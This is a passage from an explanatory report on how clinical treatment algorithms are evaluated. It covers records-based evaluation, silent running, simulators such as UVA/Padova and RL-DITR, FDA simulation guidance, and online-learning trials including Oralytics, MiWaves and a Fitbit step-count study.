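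Some researchers now make that check. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes a random rule and uses one learning algorithm throughout, so that only the reward varies. But evaluation from records alone remains common. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) used the direct method to evaluate a rule for adjusting herbal medicine in patients with bowel disease. The rule scored 0.552 and the clinicians 0.063, but the measure penalizes stepping up treatment in patients who are well, so some of the gap may come from scoring doctors on a goal they weren't pursuing. Patients were in remission at the next visit 70.0% of the time when doctors had acted as the rule would have, and 59.6% when they hadn't, but that difference could also arise if the first group was healthier. Li and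 colleagues say that the rule needs prospective testing before routine use.

### Silent running

Past records are also tidier than live ones. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the AI Clinician had used some laboratory results that doctors would not have had in time. In preparing records from other hospitals, they found more than 10,000 text labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine. They also had to exclude many hospitals that did not record the real-time rate of drug pumps. Software that works on a cleaned-up database could fail when first used in such a hospital.

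Silent running can reveal these faults without affecting anyone's care. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes it the second of three phases. Researchers first develop and test a model on existing data, then run it on current patients while hiding its output from the people treating them. Clinicians use the model only in the third phase, a prospective study that measures its effect on care.

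For software that only makes predictions, a silent run is close to a full test. If the software predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall within an hour, the researchers can check an hour later, although a doctor who also saw the danger may have prevented the fall. Because the predictions are made before anyone knows the outcomes, nobody can tune the software to those outcomes.

Developers learn much less from a silent run about treatment recommendations. If the vasopressor software from earlier sections recommends a high dose and the doctor gives a low one, the outcome reflects the low dose. If the two agree, the outcome is what the doctor would have achieved anyway. Silent running therefore produces new records with the same problem as the old ones. In three months, ten hospitals that each treat 20 patients a month would supply 600 patients. With ten decisions per patient and a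 70% chance of agreement on each, about 17 patients would receive the recommended treatment at every decision.

The developer can still learn how often the software and doctors disagree, for which patients, and by how much. Independent specialists can review the largest disagreements for dangerous recommendations. They may also reject some good recommendations, because a rule that improves on current practice has to differ from it. The disagreements also help in planning a trial, since the software can help or harm only patients whose treatment it would change.

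Researchers also need to decide beforehand what to do if the silent software appears to detect a danger that the doctors have missed. Withholding the warning could harm the patient. But the warning might be wrong, and if researchers pass on many warnings, the software is influencing care without having passed its test.

Silent running also can't show how doctors respond to advice, including whether they follow bad recommendations or dismiss good ones. Researchers have to study this separately, as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) did in a physical simulation with safe and unsafe recommendations.

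Silent running also prevents an algorithm from learning from its own choices, which is the main advantage of online learning. The algorithm may choose an exploratory dose, but no patient receives it, so there is no result to learn from. It can still update on the doses doctors gave, but that is offline learning on newer records.

### What the records can answer

Past records are most informative when doctors treat similar patients differently for reasons unrelated to the patients' condition. If one doctor usually starts vasopressors early and another waits, and patients see whichever doctor is on duty, the records come close to a randomized comparison of the two habits. A developer can use such records to compare common doses, find groups in which the usual choice seems to do badly, and discard rules that recommend something clearly dangerous.

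Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay within this range by considering only actions that doctors took often enough to evaluate. They also suggest letting a rule offer more than one acceptable action. If a rule allows two neighboring doses, and doctors gave one or the other 85% of the time, about 3,300 of 17,000 patients match it over ten decisions. Only 480 match a rule that allows a single dose that doctors gave 70% of the time. However, a rule that allows both doses gives less guidance about which is better.

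The records hold no evidence about how a dose affects a kind of patient who never received it. The denominator in the importance sampling formula is zero, and a model that predicts the result is extrapolating from other doses or other patients. Rarely given doses are nearly as difficult to evaluate, because doctors usually had a special reason for choosing them. If almost everyone with very low blood pressure gets a vasopressor, the few who don't may include dying patients who have chosen comfort care, and their deaths show nothing about what the drug would have done for other patients. Records also lack evidence about new drugs and about combinations of treatments that hospitals forbid. A developer can learn about these only by predicting the result with a simulator or giving the treatment to someone.

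## Testing on simulated patients

A simulator can predict the outcome of any dose without a patient taking it, although the prediction may be wrong. Algorithms therefore usually do the exploration that would be hard to justify on a ward in a simulator instead.

### Why developers simulate first

An algorithm that starts with no information about the right insulin dose has to try some bad ones. On a simulator these mistakes harm no patients, so the developer doesn't have to establish equipoise or ask anyone's consent while the algorithm is at its worst. An algorithm trained on virtual patients can begin its first trial with doses much closer to ordinary practice.

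A developer can also try dangerous actions that are missing from the records, such as giving the maximum dose of a vasopressor to a virtual patient with normal blood pressure. The developer can simulate a faulty monitor or a dose that arrives an hour late.

Simulation also makes it easier to find rare failures that a trial of a few hundred people may miss. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of methods for controlling blood glucose, reports that one insulin simulator runs 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds. At that speed, it could simulate 90 days of treatment for each of 300 virtual patients in about 15 hours. A failure that happened once in 10,000 patient-days would have a 93% chance of appearing at least once in that run.

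A simulator can only produce failures that its equations allow. In *SAFE_DTx*, Rim (2026) simulated 100 people with depression using a therapy app for 56 days. A strategy without safety limits caused simulated adverse events in more than half of the runs, and one with limits caused none. But Rim had programmed the danger into the simulator, as a small chance of a sharp drop in mood when sessions were too frequent or intense. Rim describes the exercise as a stress test of the software's limits and says it is not evidence of clinical effectiveness.

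Developers can also use a simulator to set the reward, the update schedule and the safety limits before they register a trial, so that they don't have to change them midway. In *Closed-Loop digital therapeutics empowered by deep reinforcement learning and wearable sensing*, Dong, Chen and Peng (2026) set the reward this way for an algorithm that adjusts exercise after knee ligament surgery. They tried different reward weights on 200 virtual patients, then asked two senior surgeons to choose among the best trade-offs. The final reward subtracts 10 points for a safety violation, far more than a patient's progress in one cycle can add.

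Finally, simulation gives reviewers something to examine. Nobody can know in advance what treatment rule a learning algorithm will reach by week 30 of a trial, but a developer can simulate the trial a thousand times and show how much the week-30 rules differ and how often they recommend a dose that a specialist would reject. In Dong and colleagues' results, for example, the algorithm was 3.5 times as likely to tell slow healers as fast healers to put less weight on the leg, which a surgeon can judge without understanding the algorithm.

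### Equations of the body

Some diseases are well enough understood for researchers to write the simulator as a set of equations. The best-known example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. It represents the body as a few connected compartments, with glucose and insulin moving between them. In simplified form,

change in blood glucose = glucose absorbed from food + glucose released by the liver − glucose the body uses − glucose lost in urine.

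Insulin reduces the amount of glucose the liver releases and increases the amount the body uses. Other equations describe how food leaves the stomach and how injected insulin reaches the blood.

According to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, the simulator has four parts: the virtual patient, a glucose sensor with measurement errors, the program that chooses the dose, and an insulin pump. Developers supply their own dosing program. In each cycle, the sensor passes a slightly wrong reading to the program, the program chooses a dose, the pump delivers it, and the equations give the patient's next glucose level.

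Each virtual patient is a set of values for the numbers in the equations, such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* explains that the simulator's creators drew these values at random from distributions describing people with type 1 diabetes. This gave them 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Many studies use a smaller set of 30.

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal studies in preclinical testing of *closed-loop* systems, in which software controls an insulin pump using sensor readings. Papers often shorten this to "FDA-approved," which overstates the decision, because developers still had to test their systems on people. The FDA has since accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical studies of some other products, including certain modified insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In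 Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*.

The version of the simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 underestimated hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar), the main danger of insulin. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes how researchers revised the simulator in 2013 to correct this. They changed how insulin acts when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone the body releases to raise glucose.

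Neither version accounted for the time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. In real people, insulin sensitivity changes over the day, and glucose often rises before waking (the dawn phenomenon). A 2017 version added both, but *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* reports that the commercial version it used still left out the daily changes in sensitivity. Readers of a study that used the UVA/Padova simulator therefore need to know which version it used.

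### A patient model learned from records

Type 2 diabetes in hospital patients is harder to model with equations, because patients vary more and take several drugs at once. Researchers can instead train a model on records to predict how patients respond, and use it as the simulator. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a system of this kind from Shanghai.

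Its developers started with the records of 12,981 inpatients who received insulin at two hospitals between 2013 and 2021, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and used the records to train a *patient model*, which takes a patient's history and a proposed insulin dose and predicts the glucose level in the next period. Feeding each prediction back into the model can simulate a whole day or longer.

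They then trained the treatment rule on the patient model. The rule proposed a dose between 1 and 40 units, the patient model predicted the result, and a reward from −1 to 1 scored the predicted glucose, with −1 for anything below 3.9 mmol/L. The rule then proposed the next dose. The training also penalized the rule for departing from the doctors' recorded doses. This kept it from drifting toward doses for which the patient model had little data, but also limited how far it could improve on the doctors.

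The patient model's glucose predictions for the next day were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L for patients it had not seen, and by 2.28 on a second set of records. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, so the average error is about a third of its width. If the model predicts 6.0 and the true value is lower by the average error, the patient is just below the lower limit. The model predicted trends better than single readings, and the developers found that its total rewards tracked how often patients were in range. It was reasonable for comparing dosing habits but unreliable for predicting whether a particular dose would cause low glucose.

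The paper also reports that the rule's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average, less than those of competing methods, and calls this superior optimization. But a rule that copied every doctor's dose exactly would score perfectly on this measure without improving anyone's care.

### From fifteen physicians to sixteen patients

The developers next compared RL-DITR with 15 physicians on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. Three specialists, who did not know which plans came from software, set a reference dose for each. RL-DITR's doses differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average. The average difference was 1.46 units for physicians with one to three years of experience, 1.27 for those with four to seven, and 0.95 for those with eight or more. No patient received any of these doses, so the result shows only that the software doses roughly as a fairly experienced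 doctor would. In cases from another hospital, specialists preferred the software's plan to the treating physician's about 65% of the time.

In May 2022, endocrinologists at a hospital where the system was already connected to live records reviewed 40 of its plans for 20 patients at the bedside. When they reviewed plans again at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%, noticeably more than the first time. The paper attributes the increase to growing trust, but it doesn't show whether the doctors had become better at recognizing good advice or just more used to accepting it.

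In the trial that followed, between June and October 2022, 16 inpatients received, for up to five days, doses that RL-DITR recommended. Physicians had to confirm the doses twice a day and could reject them, but adopted 90.2%. Between the first and last 24 hours, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range stayed at a little over 1%. No patient had severe hypoglycemia, although with only 16 patients the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

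The paper describes no learning during the trial. The software adjusted each patient's dose in response to new measurements, but it used a fixed rule that its developers had trained beforehand. All exploration had taken place on the patient model, so the trial did not test online experimentation.

Without a control group, the trial also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software. The patients had been admitted because their glucose was poorly controlled. They ate standard meals in the hospital, and doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. To decide how many patients they needed, the researchers had estimated from earlier studies and their own hospital's data that glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 under doctors' care. The trial's results were almost exactly the same. They are therefore consistent with RL-DITR matching ordinary specialist care,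 but are not evidence that it did better.

A later trial of a related system from the same Shanghai hospital shows why a control group matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the system, iNCDSS, in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomized 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin dosing by iNCDSS or by senior endocrinologists. Patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the software was probably about as good as the specialists, which is useful for hospitals that have none. Without the control group, readers might have credited the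 software with an improvement that the endocrinologists' patients also achieved.

### Where virtual and real patients differ

Simulators can leave out physiology that affects dosing. If a simulator underestimates hypoglycemia, a dosing rule that barely meets the safety limit in simulation will cause too much hypoglycemia in people. If the simulated patient responds to breakfast exactly as to dinner, the algorithm won't learn different doses for the two meals. Researchers can add the effects they know are missing, and some newer simulators include exercise, but they can't add effects nobody has noticed.

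Behavior is harder to model because no equation describes it. People skip doses, misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal, or stop using an app. RL-DITR's developers avoided much of this by working in a hospital, where staff give the injections and the kitchen provides uniform meals. They acknowledge that the model would have to include diet and physical activity before it could serve people at home.

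*A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation* (Chatterjee and Avazov, 2026) describes a simulator of daily health habits that includes some of these problems. Its virtual users may ignore advice, lose habits over time, drop out and come back. In its experiments, more complex learning algorithms consistently beat simple ones only when the simulator was rich enough, for instance when the effect of advice depended on the user's circumstances. A developer who compares algorithms on a simpler simulator could therefore choose the wrong one for real users.

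A simulated behavior is not necessarily realistic, though. Dong and colleagues' simulator assumes that patients complete 80% of their exercises on average, with some variation. They trained their algorithm on 1,000 virtual patients and tested it on 500 new ones drawn from the same distributions. It caused re-injuries in 2.8% of the test patients, compared with 7.0% for an aggressive fixed program. This shows that the algorithm works on new patients who fit its developers' assumptions, but the result would have been the same if real tendons healed half as fast as the simulated ones. Dong and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality their most important limitation and say that their results cannot be equated with clinical benefit.

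A learning algorithm also tends to choose treatments whose benefits the simulator overestimates, even if the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose five doses would work equally well, and the simulator's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L. If the algorithm picks the dose with the best prediction, that prediction will on average be about 1.2 mmol/L too favorable. With 40 doses, it would be about 2.2 mmol/L too favorable. In practice the errors for neighboring doses tend to be similar, which makes the effect smaller. But an algorithm that trains for millions of steps has many chances to find a dose that works only in the simulator.

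Learned simulators also carry the risk of inheriting the confounding in the records. Suppose doctors give less insulin to patients who aren't eating, but nobody records the missed meals. These patients' glucose stays low because they aren't eating, but a model trained on the records could learn that less insulin leads to lower glucose. A rule trained on that model would then give too little insulin to people who are eating normally. Physiological equations don't have this problem, since researchers write the effect of insulin into them directly.

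Developers can reduce these risks by penalizing a rule for departing from doctors' doses, as RL-DITR does, which keeps it close to the doses for which the patient model has the most data. They can also train a rule on one simulator and test it on a second whose builders made different assumptions. If the rule does well only on the first, it has probably learned that simulator's mistakes. *Diabetes Technology* says that simulation helps developers test extreme situations and discard poor designs, but that a good simulated result doesn't guarantee the program will perform well in people.

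### An error that evaluation on records missed

Simulators are imperfect, but unlike records, they let the researcher check a prediction against what happens next. Frost and colleagues used this to test a widespread practice in research on treatment rules. Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular ones, so researchers divide the records into equal blocks of time and average what happened in each. Of the 50 studies Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had used regular time steps of this kind. Four-hour blocks are common in research on sepsis, and critics of the AI Clinician had already objected to them.

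Grouping patient records into time blocks can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal until 9:10, when it jumps, and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:24. With four-hour blocks starting at 8:00, both events fall in the same block. Researchers usually pair each block's treatment with the measurements from the block before, to avoid crediting doctors with information they did not yet have. In the resulting data, the nurse raises the insulin while glucose is normal, and glucose jumps afterward. An algorithm could learn from many such cases that insulin raises glucose.

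Frost and colleagues first used the real records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions to check how often grouping data into time blocks puts events in the wrong order. They looked for high glucose readings that led to more insulin and low readings that led to less. Staff usually reacted within about 15 minutes. Even with one-hour blocks, more than 70% of these pairs ended up in the wrong order, and longer blocks made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose.

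To find out whether this matters for treatment, the researchers needed patients on whom they could try the resulting rules. They used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which they modified so that decisions came at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. In place of a doctor, they used an algorithm that had learned by trial and error on the virtual patients, choosing a version that was competent but left room for improvement. They recorded its decisions and trained three offline algorithms on four forms of these records: the originals, a version that cut every decision into ten-minute steps, and versions in two-hour and four-hour blocks. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination and tested the rules on virtual patients they had held back.

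Every rule trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated doctor whose decisions it had learned from. Some scored up to 60% lower than rules trained on the original records. Only the original records led to rules that consistently kept patients in the target range longer and avoided more of the extreme glucose levels that ended a simulated stay early.

Evaluating the rules on the records did not reveal this. When Frost and colleagues estimated each rule's performance from data in the same blocks, as most studies would have to, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the rules' actual performance on the virtual patients. The evaluation data contained the same reversed sequences as the training data, so the mistakes scored as good decisions. Estimates from the original records were fairly accurate. A team that used blocks and had no simulator could therefore have taken a harmful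 rule into a clinical trial on the basis of encouraging estimates.

The size of the loss may be different in hospitals. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas a real nurse returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse, and the virtual patients had far fewer measurements than real ones. Frost and colleagues also tested only algorithms that learn without a patient model, so the results are weak evidence about systems like RL-DITR. But the simulator's physiology matters less for comparing forms of the data than for judging a single dosing rule, because all the rules faced the same virtual patients.

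### Justifying a simulator to the FDA

A developer who wants to use simulated results in an application has to persuade the FDA that the simulator is good enough. The agency's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), builds on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It sets out nine steps, which officials explained in an FDA webinar of the same title (2024). The guidance does not specify how much evidence any given application needs.

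The developer first states a question about the real world as precisely as possible. For example, "Does the vasopressor software keep blood pressure below a set ceiling if the monitor fails for ten minutes?" is precise enough, but "Is the software safe?" is too broad. The developer then describes the *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

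The third step is to judge the *model risk*, which combines influence and consequence. Influence is how much the answer depends on the simulator compared with other evidence. Consequence is the harm a wrong answer could do to patients, whatever the quality of the model. For the vasopressor software, a wrong answer could lead to a patient's death. If the simulator is the only evidence, its influence is high, and the FDA will expect strong support for the simulator. If the developer also has a silent run and a small supervised study, the influence is lower. The same simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. In 2008, for example, the UVA/Padova simulator was good enough to replace animal testing but not human testing.

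In the next three steps, the developer plans how to test the simulator. The guidance separates *verification*, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly and needs no patients, from *validation*, which compares its predictions with real observations. These observations must be independent of the data used to build the model, so a good fit to the original data is weaker evidence. For virtual patients, the developer can compare the whole simulated group with a real population instead of matching each virtual patient to a real one. Tests should be more rigorous for riskier uses. A low-risk use might need a comparison with a single sample, while a high-risk use might need a statistically meaningful number of samples. Before testing starts, the developer also explains why the planned tests would be enough, and the FDA recommends asking for its comments at this stage.

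In the last three steps, the developer runs the tests, judges whether the results support the intended use, and writes a report. If some tests miss their targets, the developer can argue that the model is still adequate. At the webinar, someone asked whether the FDA might authorize a device in the highest risk class on simulation alone. An official answered that this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice.

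The process suits a fixed device better than a learning one. Validation shows that a simulator is accurate for the doses and patients in the comparison data, but an algorithm that explores may go beyond that data, where the simulator is least reliable. A developer could limit the software to the validated range of doses, or validate the simulator again on the doses the algorithm ended up choosing.

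The guidance is also limited to models based on physical or biological principles, so it covers the UVA/Padova simulator but not a patient model learned entirely from records, like RL-DITR's. For simulators that combine equations with a learned model, officials advised separating the two as far as possible, applying the guidance to the equations, and talking to the agency early about the learned part. According to RAPS, the trade group AdvaMed objected to the draft guidance, arguing that the FDA should judge models by their context of use and not by their type. The objection is partly persuasive, since the question of how much a decision depends on the model applies equally to both types.

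The FDA has already applied that question to learned models in its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, though for drugs and biological products rather than devices. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the draft has seven steps and defines risk in the same way, by the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Until the agency writes something similar for devices, the developer of a learned patient model can follow the same steps voluntarily, but has to agree with the FDA case by case on what will be enough.

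## Trials in which an algorithm did learn on participants

The developers of Oralytics, a program that prompts people to brush their teeth, did much of the preparation described in the last section. They compared learning methods on simulators that used earlier brushing data, and ran a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. Then they let an algorithm learn on patients from the dental clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2025), explain how the demands of a clinical trial shaped the design.

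### Two decisions a day

From September 2023 to July 2024, 79 people at risk of dental disease used a toothbrush with sensors and a phone app for 70 days each. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether the app would send a prompt around the participant's usual brushing time. A prompt might give feedback on recent brushing, ask a question, or offer a chance to win a gift for the participant or a charity. The algorithm made these decisions for every participant, so there was no comparison group. Instead, the trial was *micro-randomized*, meaning the software randomized each person again at every decision. Analysts can compare brushing after a prompt with brushing after no prompt.

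The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling and applied one treatment rule to everybody. Its inputs were the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday morning it revised the rule using all the data collected so far. About five people joined every two weeks, so the earliest participants finished their 70 days when only about 25 had enrolled. As in PowerED, most of what the algorithm eventually learned could help only people who joined later.

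### Planning for failure

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register trials in advance. Because the algorithm was part of the treatment, the researchers had to register its design too. If engineers had rewritten it midway to fix a problem, other scientists could not have known exactly what treatment the participants received. The algorithm therefore had to run without ad hoc changes, and the team decided beforehand what the software would do when something broke.

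Each morning, the software made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, although it needed only that day's. If a phone failed to fetch a new schedule, the app followed the last one it had. If the software could not build a schedule, it set the chance of a prompt at 50% for every decision. If data arrived late or damaged, the software stored them but did not learn from them.

The team needed all three fallbacks. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024, and on each of those days 23 or 24 people relied on the schedules already on their phones. Three other times, the software could not read its database and used the 50% rule, for seven people in all. The 50% rule also protects the later analysis, because the randomization probability is known even when the algorithm has crashed.

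The second constraint was the small amount of data from each person. Brushing varies a lot from day to day, and 140 decisions are too few to learn a separate rule for each participant, so the developers pooled data across participants. They later checked this choice by simulating the trial 500 times with each method, using a model of the actual participants. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, but a 0.3-second difference is too small to matter for dental health, so the result mainly shows that pooling did no harm.

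Another worry was that people would tire of the prompts. A bandit algorithm ignores later effects, so the developers put them into the reward:

R = Q − C,

where Q is the quality of the next brushing and C is a charge for sending a prompt, which is zero if the algorithm sends none. One part of the charge applies when the person has been brushing well and has already had a fair number of prompts that week. The other part applies when the number of prompts passes a second threshold, however well the person brushes.

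The researchers also modified Thompson sampling to set the odds of choosing each option with a smooth S-shaped curve that has a floor and a ceiling. A small difference in the data would then change the odds only slightly, which makes two runs of the same trial more likely to end with similar rules.

### What the algorithm learned

An engineering fault caused the system to save the data of 7 participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave them out, which left 72. They then asked whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For a given situation s, they tracked the estimated benefit of a prompt in units of its own uncertainty:

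(estimated benefit of a prompt in s) / (standard deviation of that estimate).

When an algorithm acts on its own early guesses, a value can rise week after week by chance rather than because the algorithm is learning. The researchers therefore reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated participants for whom prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the real trend with the simulated ones.

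They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three. On evenings when a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the algorithm learned that a prompt helped, and the simulations rarely produced such a trend. On mornings when a person had been brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app, it learned that a prompt did not help, and this also held up. On mornings with poor brushing, more prompts and no use of the app, the estimated benefit rose convincingly, but the simulations often produced the same rise when prompts did nothing, so the algorithm's estimates alone were not enough to show that prompts helped.

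This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm learned something in a few situations, but it does not show that the learning improved participants' brushing. Trella and colleagues' paper does not cover the trial's main health analysis, which is the effect of a prompt on the next brushing.

The app timed its prompts by the brushing hours that participants had reported at the start, and these never changed, so no learning rule could have fixed poor timing. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered 69 of the participants and left out ten because synchronization problems had caused messages outside the 70 days. The app sent prompts in 3,319 half-day windows. Participants brushed in 1,808 of these, but in 47.6% of those cases they brushed before the prompt. So only about 950 prompts, or 29%, were followed by brushing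 in the same window, after 2.2 hours on average. The algorithm was therefore estimating the benefit of prompts that often came too late to improve brushing, which is probably smaller than the benefit of well-timed ones.

Gullapalli and colleagues' remedy is to learn each person's brushing time as well. Their method keeps an estimate for each participant, updates it with each day's data, and schedules the next prompt accordingly. They count a prompt as well timed if

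0 < B − I ≤ C,

where I is the scheduled time, B is the next brushing, and C is the longest acceptable gap in hours. On the recorded data and in simulation, their times met this test more often than the fixed ones.

The timing method is now being used in a randomized trial, apparently the second phase of Oralytics. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registration, describes a plan to enroll 230 adults from three groups of community dental clinics in California. For 19 weeks, all are to get ordinary instruction in brushing, and half are also to get the coaching app. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, another registry copy, lists a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027. So far, Gullapalli and colleagues report only that preliminary results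 agree with their earlier tests of the method. It is still unknown whether people brush better. The trial cannot separate the value of learning from the value of coaching, because nobody in it gets the same coaching without the learning.

### Watching an algorithm while it learns

A trial of an algorithm that changes weekly needs the safety board and record checks of a drug trial, and also someone to check that the algorithm is running as planned, because a fault can alter participants' treatment and then corrupt what the algorithm learns next. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, call the goal *algorithm fidelity*, which means keeping participants safe from the algorithm's mistakes and keeping the data fit for analysis. They recommend storing every state, action, reward and assignment probability,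 along with the random seeds and the version of the code. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, suggest testing whether a team has stored enough by replaying the logged data to check whether the software makes the same decisions again.

The fullest guidance is *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which sorts faults into three levels. A red fault harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, and the team must fix it at once. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions properly. A green fault needs only documentation, so that analysts can allow for it later. A good fallback can turn a red fault into a yellow one. For example, if the algorithm crashes but the app still sends sensible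 prompts, the engineers can take a day to repair it. A fallback doesn't help if staff discover only at the end of a week that someone received far too many messages.

The guidelines draw on Oralytics and on MiWaves, an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. Researchers recruited 122 MiWaves participants through social media, and each took part for 30 days between March and May 2024. Twice a day, participants answered questions about matters such as their cannabis use and sleep, and the algorithm decided whether to follow up with a message. It updated its decision rule daily. Its reward was engagement with the app, a different outcome from cannabis use and easier to measure. In *It felt more real* (2025), participants mostly accepted the timing and number of messages but found it burdensome when a message asked them to type an answer or open a link.

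| What went wrong | Level | What the teams did |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: the learning service crashed on two occasions | Yellow | Phones used saved schedules, and engineers restarted the service by the next day |
| Oralytics: as enrollment grew, requests for app data passed a limit and came back empty | Yellow | The algorithm skipped the affected data, and engineers made the requests more efficient |
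| Oralytics: the central software did not wait for all the schedules and sent some phones blank ones | Green | Staff saw on a dashboard that few people had prompts, and engineers fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves: staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day, but the algorithm's list still included them, so some people got decisions meant for others | Yellow | Engineers corrected the list within a day and added a check |
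| MiWaves: the cloud computer twice ran low on memory, which crashed the algorithm and its database | Red | Engineers added memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once |

The levels describe how well the algorithm is working more than how participants are affected. The people with blank schedules received no prompts, which sounds like a red fault, but the algorithm was working and the fault lay in other software. Trella and colleagues' 2024 statement that the algorithm caused no red faults in Oralytics is consistent with this, but it doesn't cover problems in the surrounding software. The MiWaves mix-up was only yellow because the worst result was a message meant for someone else. In an insulin program, the same error could give one patient another patient's dose.

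MiWaves came after Oralytics and had better monitoring as a result. The Oralytics team was short of time, so it wrote broad checks and had staff look for red faults by hand. The MiWaves team automated those checks and sent staff a daily summary of the algorithm's decisions. Neither team found its algorithm sending an unreasonable number of messages or using probabilities outside the permitted range. This is reassuring, but both algorithms could only choose whether to send a message.

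### Whether learning helps

Oralytics and MiWaves could show that an algorithm runs and learns, but showing whether participants are better off requires a comparison group. Two earlier trials had one. In *Patient-centered pain care using artificial intelligence and mobile health tools* (2022), the group that later built the PowERED opioid program randomized 278 people with chronic back pain either to ten weekly 45-minute calls with a therapist or to an algorithm that chose each week between a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and a recorded message from the therapist. After three months, patients in the algorithm group were functioning no worse and had used less than half as much therapist time. This is probably the strongest result so far for an algorithm that learns on patients, and the gain was mainly in efficiency.

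Lauffenburger and colleagues (2024) tested daily text messages about taking diabetes medication on 60 people. The share of pills taken was 13.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1) among people who got messages from a learning algorithm than among those who got no messages. Any reminders might have helped, so the trial does not show what the learning added.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger trial that included the missing comparison. The trial randomized 13,463 users of the Fitbit activity tracker to four groups for 60 days. One group got no nudges, and the other three got one short message a day encouraging them to walk. In the second group, software picked the message's theme and time at random. In the third, it followed a fixed formula based on the obstacles to exercise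 that participants had reported. In the fourth, a bandit algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours relative to the person's usual level, and the researchers retrained it weekly on everyone's data.

The researchers named four comparisons as the main test, all in the second month. The confidence intervals here are calculated from the standard errors that Lee and colleagues report.

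| Comparison | Difference in daily steps | 95% interval | P value, adjusted for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nudges against none | +63 | −102 to 228 | 0.60 |
| Fixed formula against random | +12 | −148 to 172 | 0.88 |
| Learning against random | +147 | −15 to 309 | 0.19 |
| Learning against fixed formula | +135 | −25 to 295 | 0.20 |

None of the four main comparisons reached significance. Lee and colleagues emphasize two other results. In the first month, the learning group walked 218 more steps a day than the random group, a statistically clear difference. In the second month, it walked 210 more steps a day than the group without nudges, or about 4% of what participants had walked before the trial. Both results favor learning, but neither was a main comparison, and the team registered the trial only after running it. The data suggest that learning had a small benefit that shrank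 within two months, but they are also compatible with almost no benefit by the second month.

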